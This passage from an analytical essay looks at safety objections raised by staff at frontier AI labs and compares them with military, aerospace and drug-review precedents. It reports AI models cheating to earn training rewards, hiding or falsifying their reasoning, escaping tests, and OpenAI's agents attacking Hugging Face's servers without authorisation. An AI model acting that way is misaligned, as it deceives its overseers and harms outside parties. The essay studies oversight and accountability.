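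Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in November that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026) attributes their fears to models getting better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and showing less of their reasoning or giving false versions of it. Some staff thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep the strongest models for internal use.

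An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company would hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that, to strengthen security, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a recent model. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing models. The article's sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article doesn't show how widespread the alarm is.

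In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Wang guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all such employees. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the ability to pause, not an immediate pause. Amodei could slow Anthropic without a letter, but asking the government makes sense if slowing down alone would mostly help rivals, as the race models predict. Signing a letter is also much easier than slowing down, though.

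Much less is public about the other large developers. Google delayed its Gemini 3 Deep Think model in 2025 for safety evaluations, according to *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter. Outsiders don't know whether a specialist asked for the delay, so they can't count it as a warning acted on. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. The clearest objection to xAI's conduct came from Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at its competitor OpenAI. In July 2025 he publicly criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a published safety report. xAI published one the following month.

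Most of the evidence is about OpenAI, partly because it has had the most known incidents and partly because its staff have talked. Before being dismissed, Korbak wrote about being happy to be allowed to say "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". A company with no public objections may have fewer problems, or its employees may be quieter, as at the companies whose staff never use the whistleblowing hotline.

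### Which features carry over

AI differs most from the earlier cases in that testing it can harm outsiders. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If an engineer objects to a drone or a drug, the cautious response is usually to test it more before release. Suppose delaying the drone launch for testing costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of 50, as before, but the test itself has a 3% chance of causing the full loss of 1,000. The gain from testing falls from 40 to 10, and it disappears at 4%. Rules about release therefore come too late for some objections, so a company also needs someone with authority over training and testing.

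The lessons about **reporting lines** apply to AI companies with little change. In June, staff who knew about the message board did not convey its importance to the leaders who could have stopped the tests. An automatic duty to escalate might have helped, and OpenAI has since promised one with triggers based on severity. Such a duty would not have helped with the earlier emails, because they had already reached top executives. If executives had been required to address the hazard in writing, "we have to release on time" would have been a plainly inadequate reply.

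The American military's rule that only senior officials can accept serious risks would be useful at frontier AI companies, too. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff in effect accepted the risk of letting the agents continue, though they may not have known how serious it was. OpenAI now plans to specify who decides whether to pause a test, isolate a system or restart. The comparison with military command is weaker in other ways, because AI researchers can resign and speak out, although Coxon gave up shares to do so. Like military secrecy, commercial secrecy can still keep evidence from outsiders, and opponents of a slowdown invoke China much as commanders invoke an enemy.

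**Ownership of the risk assessment** matters for the same reason as in Gujarat's factories, but the remedy is harder to copy because the AI companies have the newest models, the computers needed to run them, and much of the expertise on them. The Aerospace Corporation's rocket engineers and Sidney Drell's panel on nuclear weapons are better precedents. A government could assemble a similar group for AI, but it would have to hire or borrow experts from the companies, and borrowed experts might expect to return to them.

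The **burden of proof** matters here too, but neither side can easily meet it. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so there is almost no record of accidents from which to estimate a rate. Each new model also behaves differently from the last, which makes the earlier record less informative. Jain's comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor avoided this problem, because specialists can show within weeks that a model has got worse. But a model exactly as dangerous as its predecessor would pass such a comparison.

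Speed matters at least as much as it did for drug reviewers. OpenAI released or planned three versions of Astra between September and November 2026, so a specialist who needed three months for a study would have finished after the company had moved to a newer version. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. But fast releases also make it easier to hold a model back. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and release a successor within about two months, whereas refusing to launch Challenger might have caused NASA a long delay.

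The question of **who bears the harm** applies almost unchanged to frontier AI companies. Keeping the tests on schedule benefited OpenAI, while Hugging Face had 41 of its servers compromised. Lawsuits and subpoenas have since moved some of the cost to OpenAI. They can do little about the harm that Coxon fears, because nobody would be left to sue or be sued after a catastrophe on that scale.

**Outside organizations** helped uncover facts that OpenAI had missed. Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI knew about it, and METR, Redwood Research and the press then revealed details that made the danger harder to deny. They help less with the wider disagreement over how dangerous AI is. Balesni has put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, calls such warnings "doomsday narratives". Huang's company profits from AI, but so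 do the companies whose staff are giving these warnings, so financial interest alone doesn't show who is right. An outsider with access could check the employees' narrower objections that OpenAI was not monitoring tests properly or that a model had become more deceptive.

More independent investigations would add to the accident record. METR has called for outside researchers to trace serious misbehaviour by AI agents to its root causes, including the training that may have encouraged it, and to judge whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At the rate OpenAI was releasing models in the autumn of 2026, it might have released another before the investigators finished.
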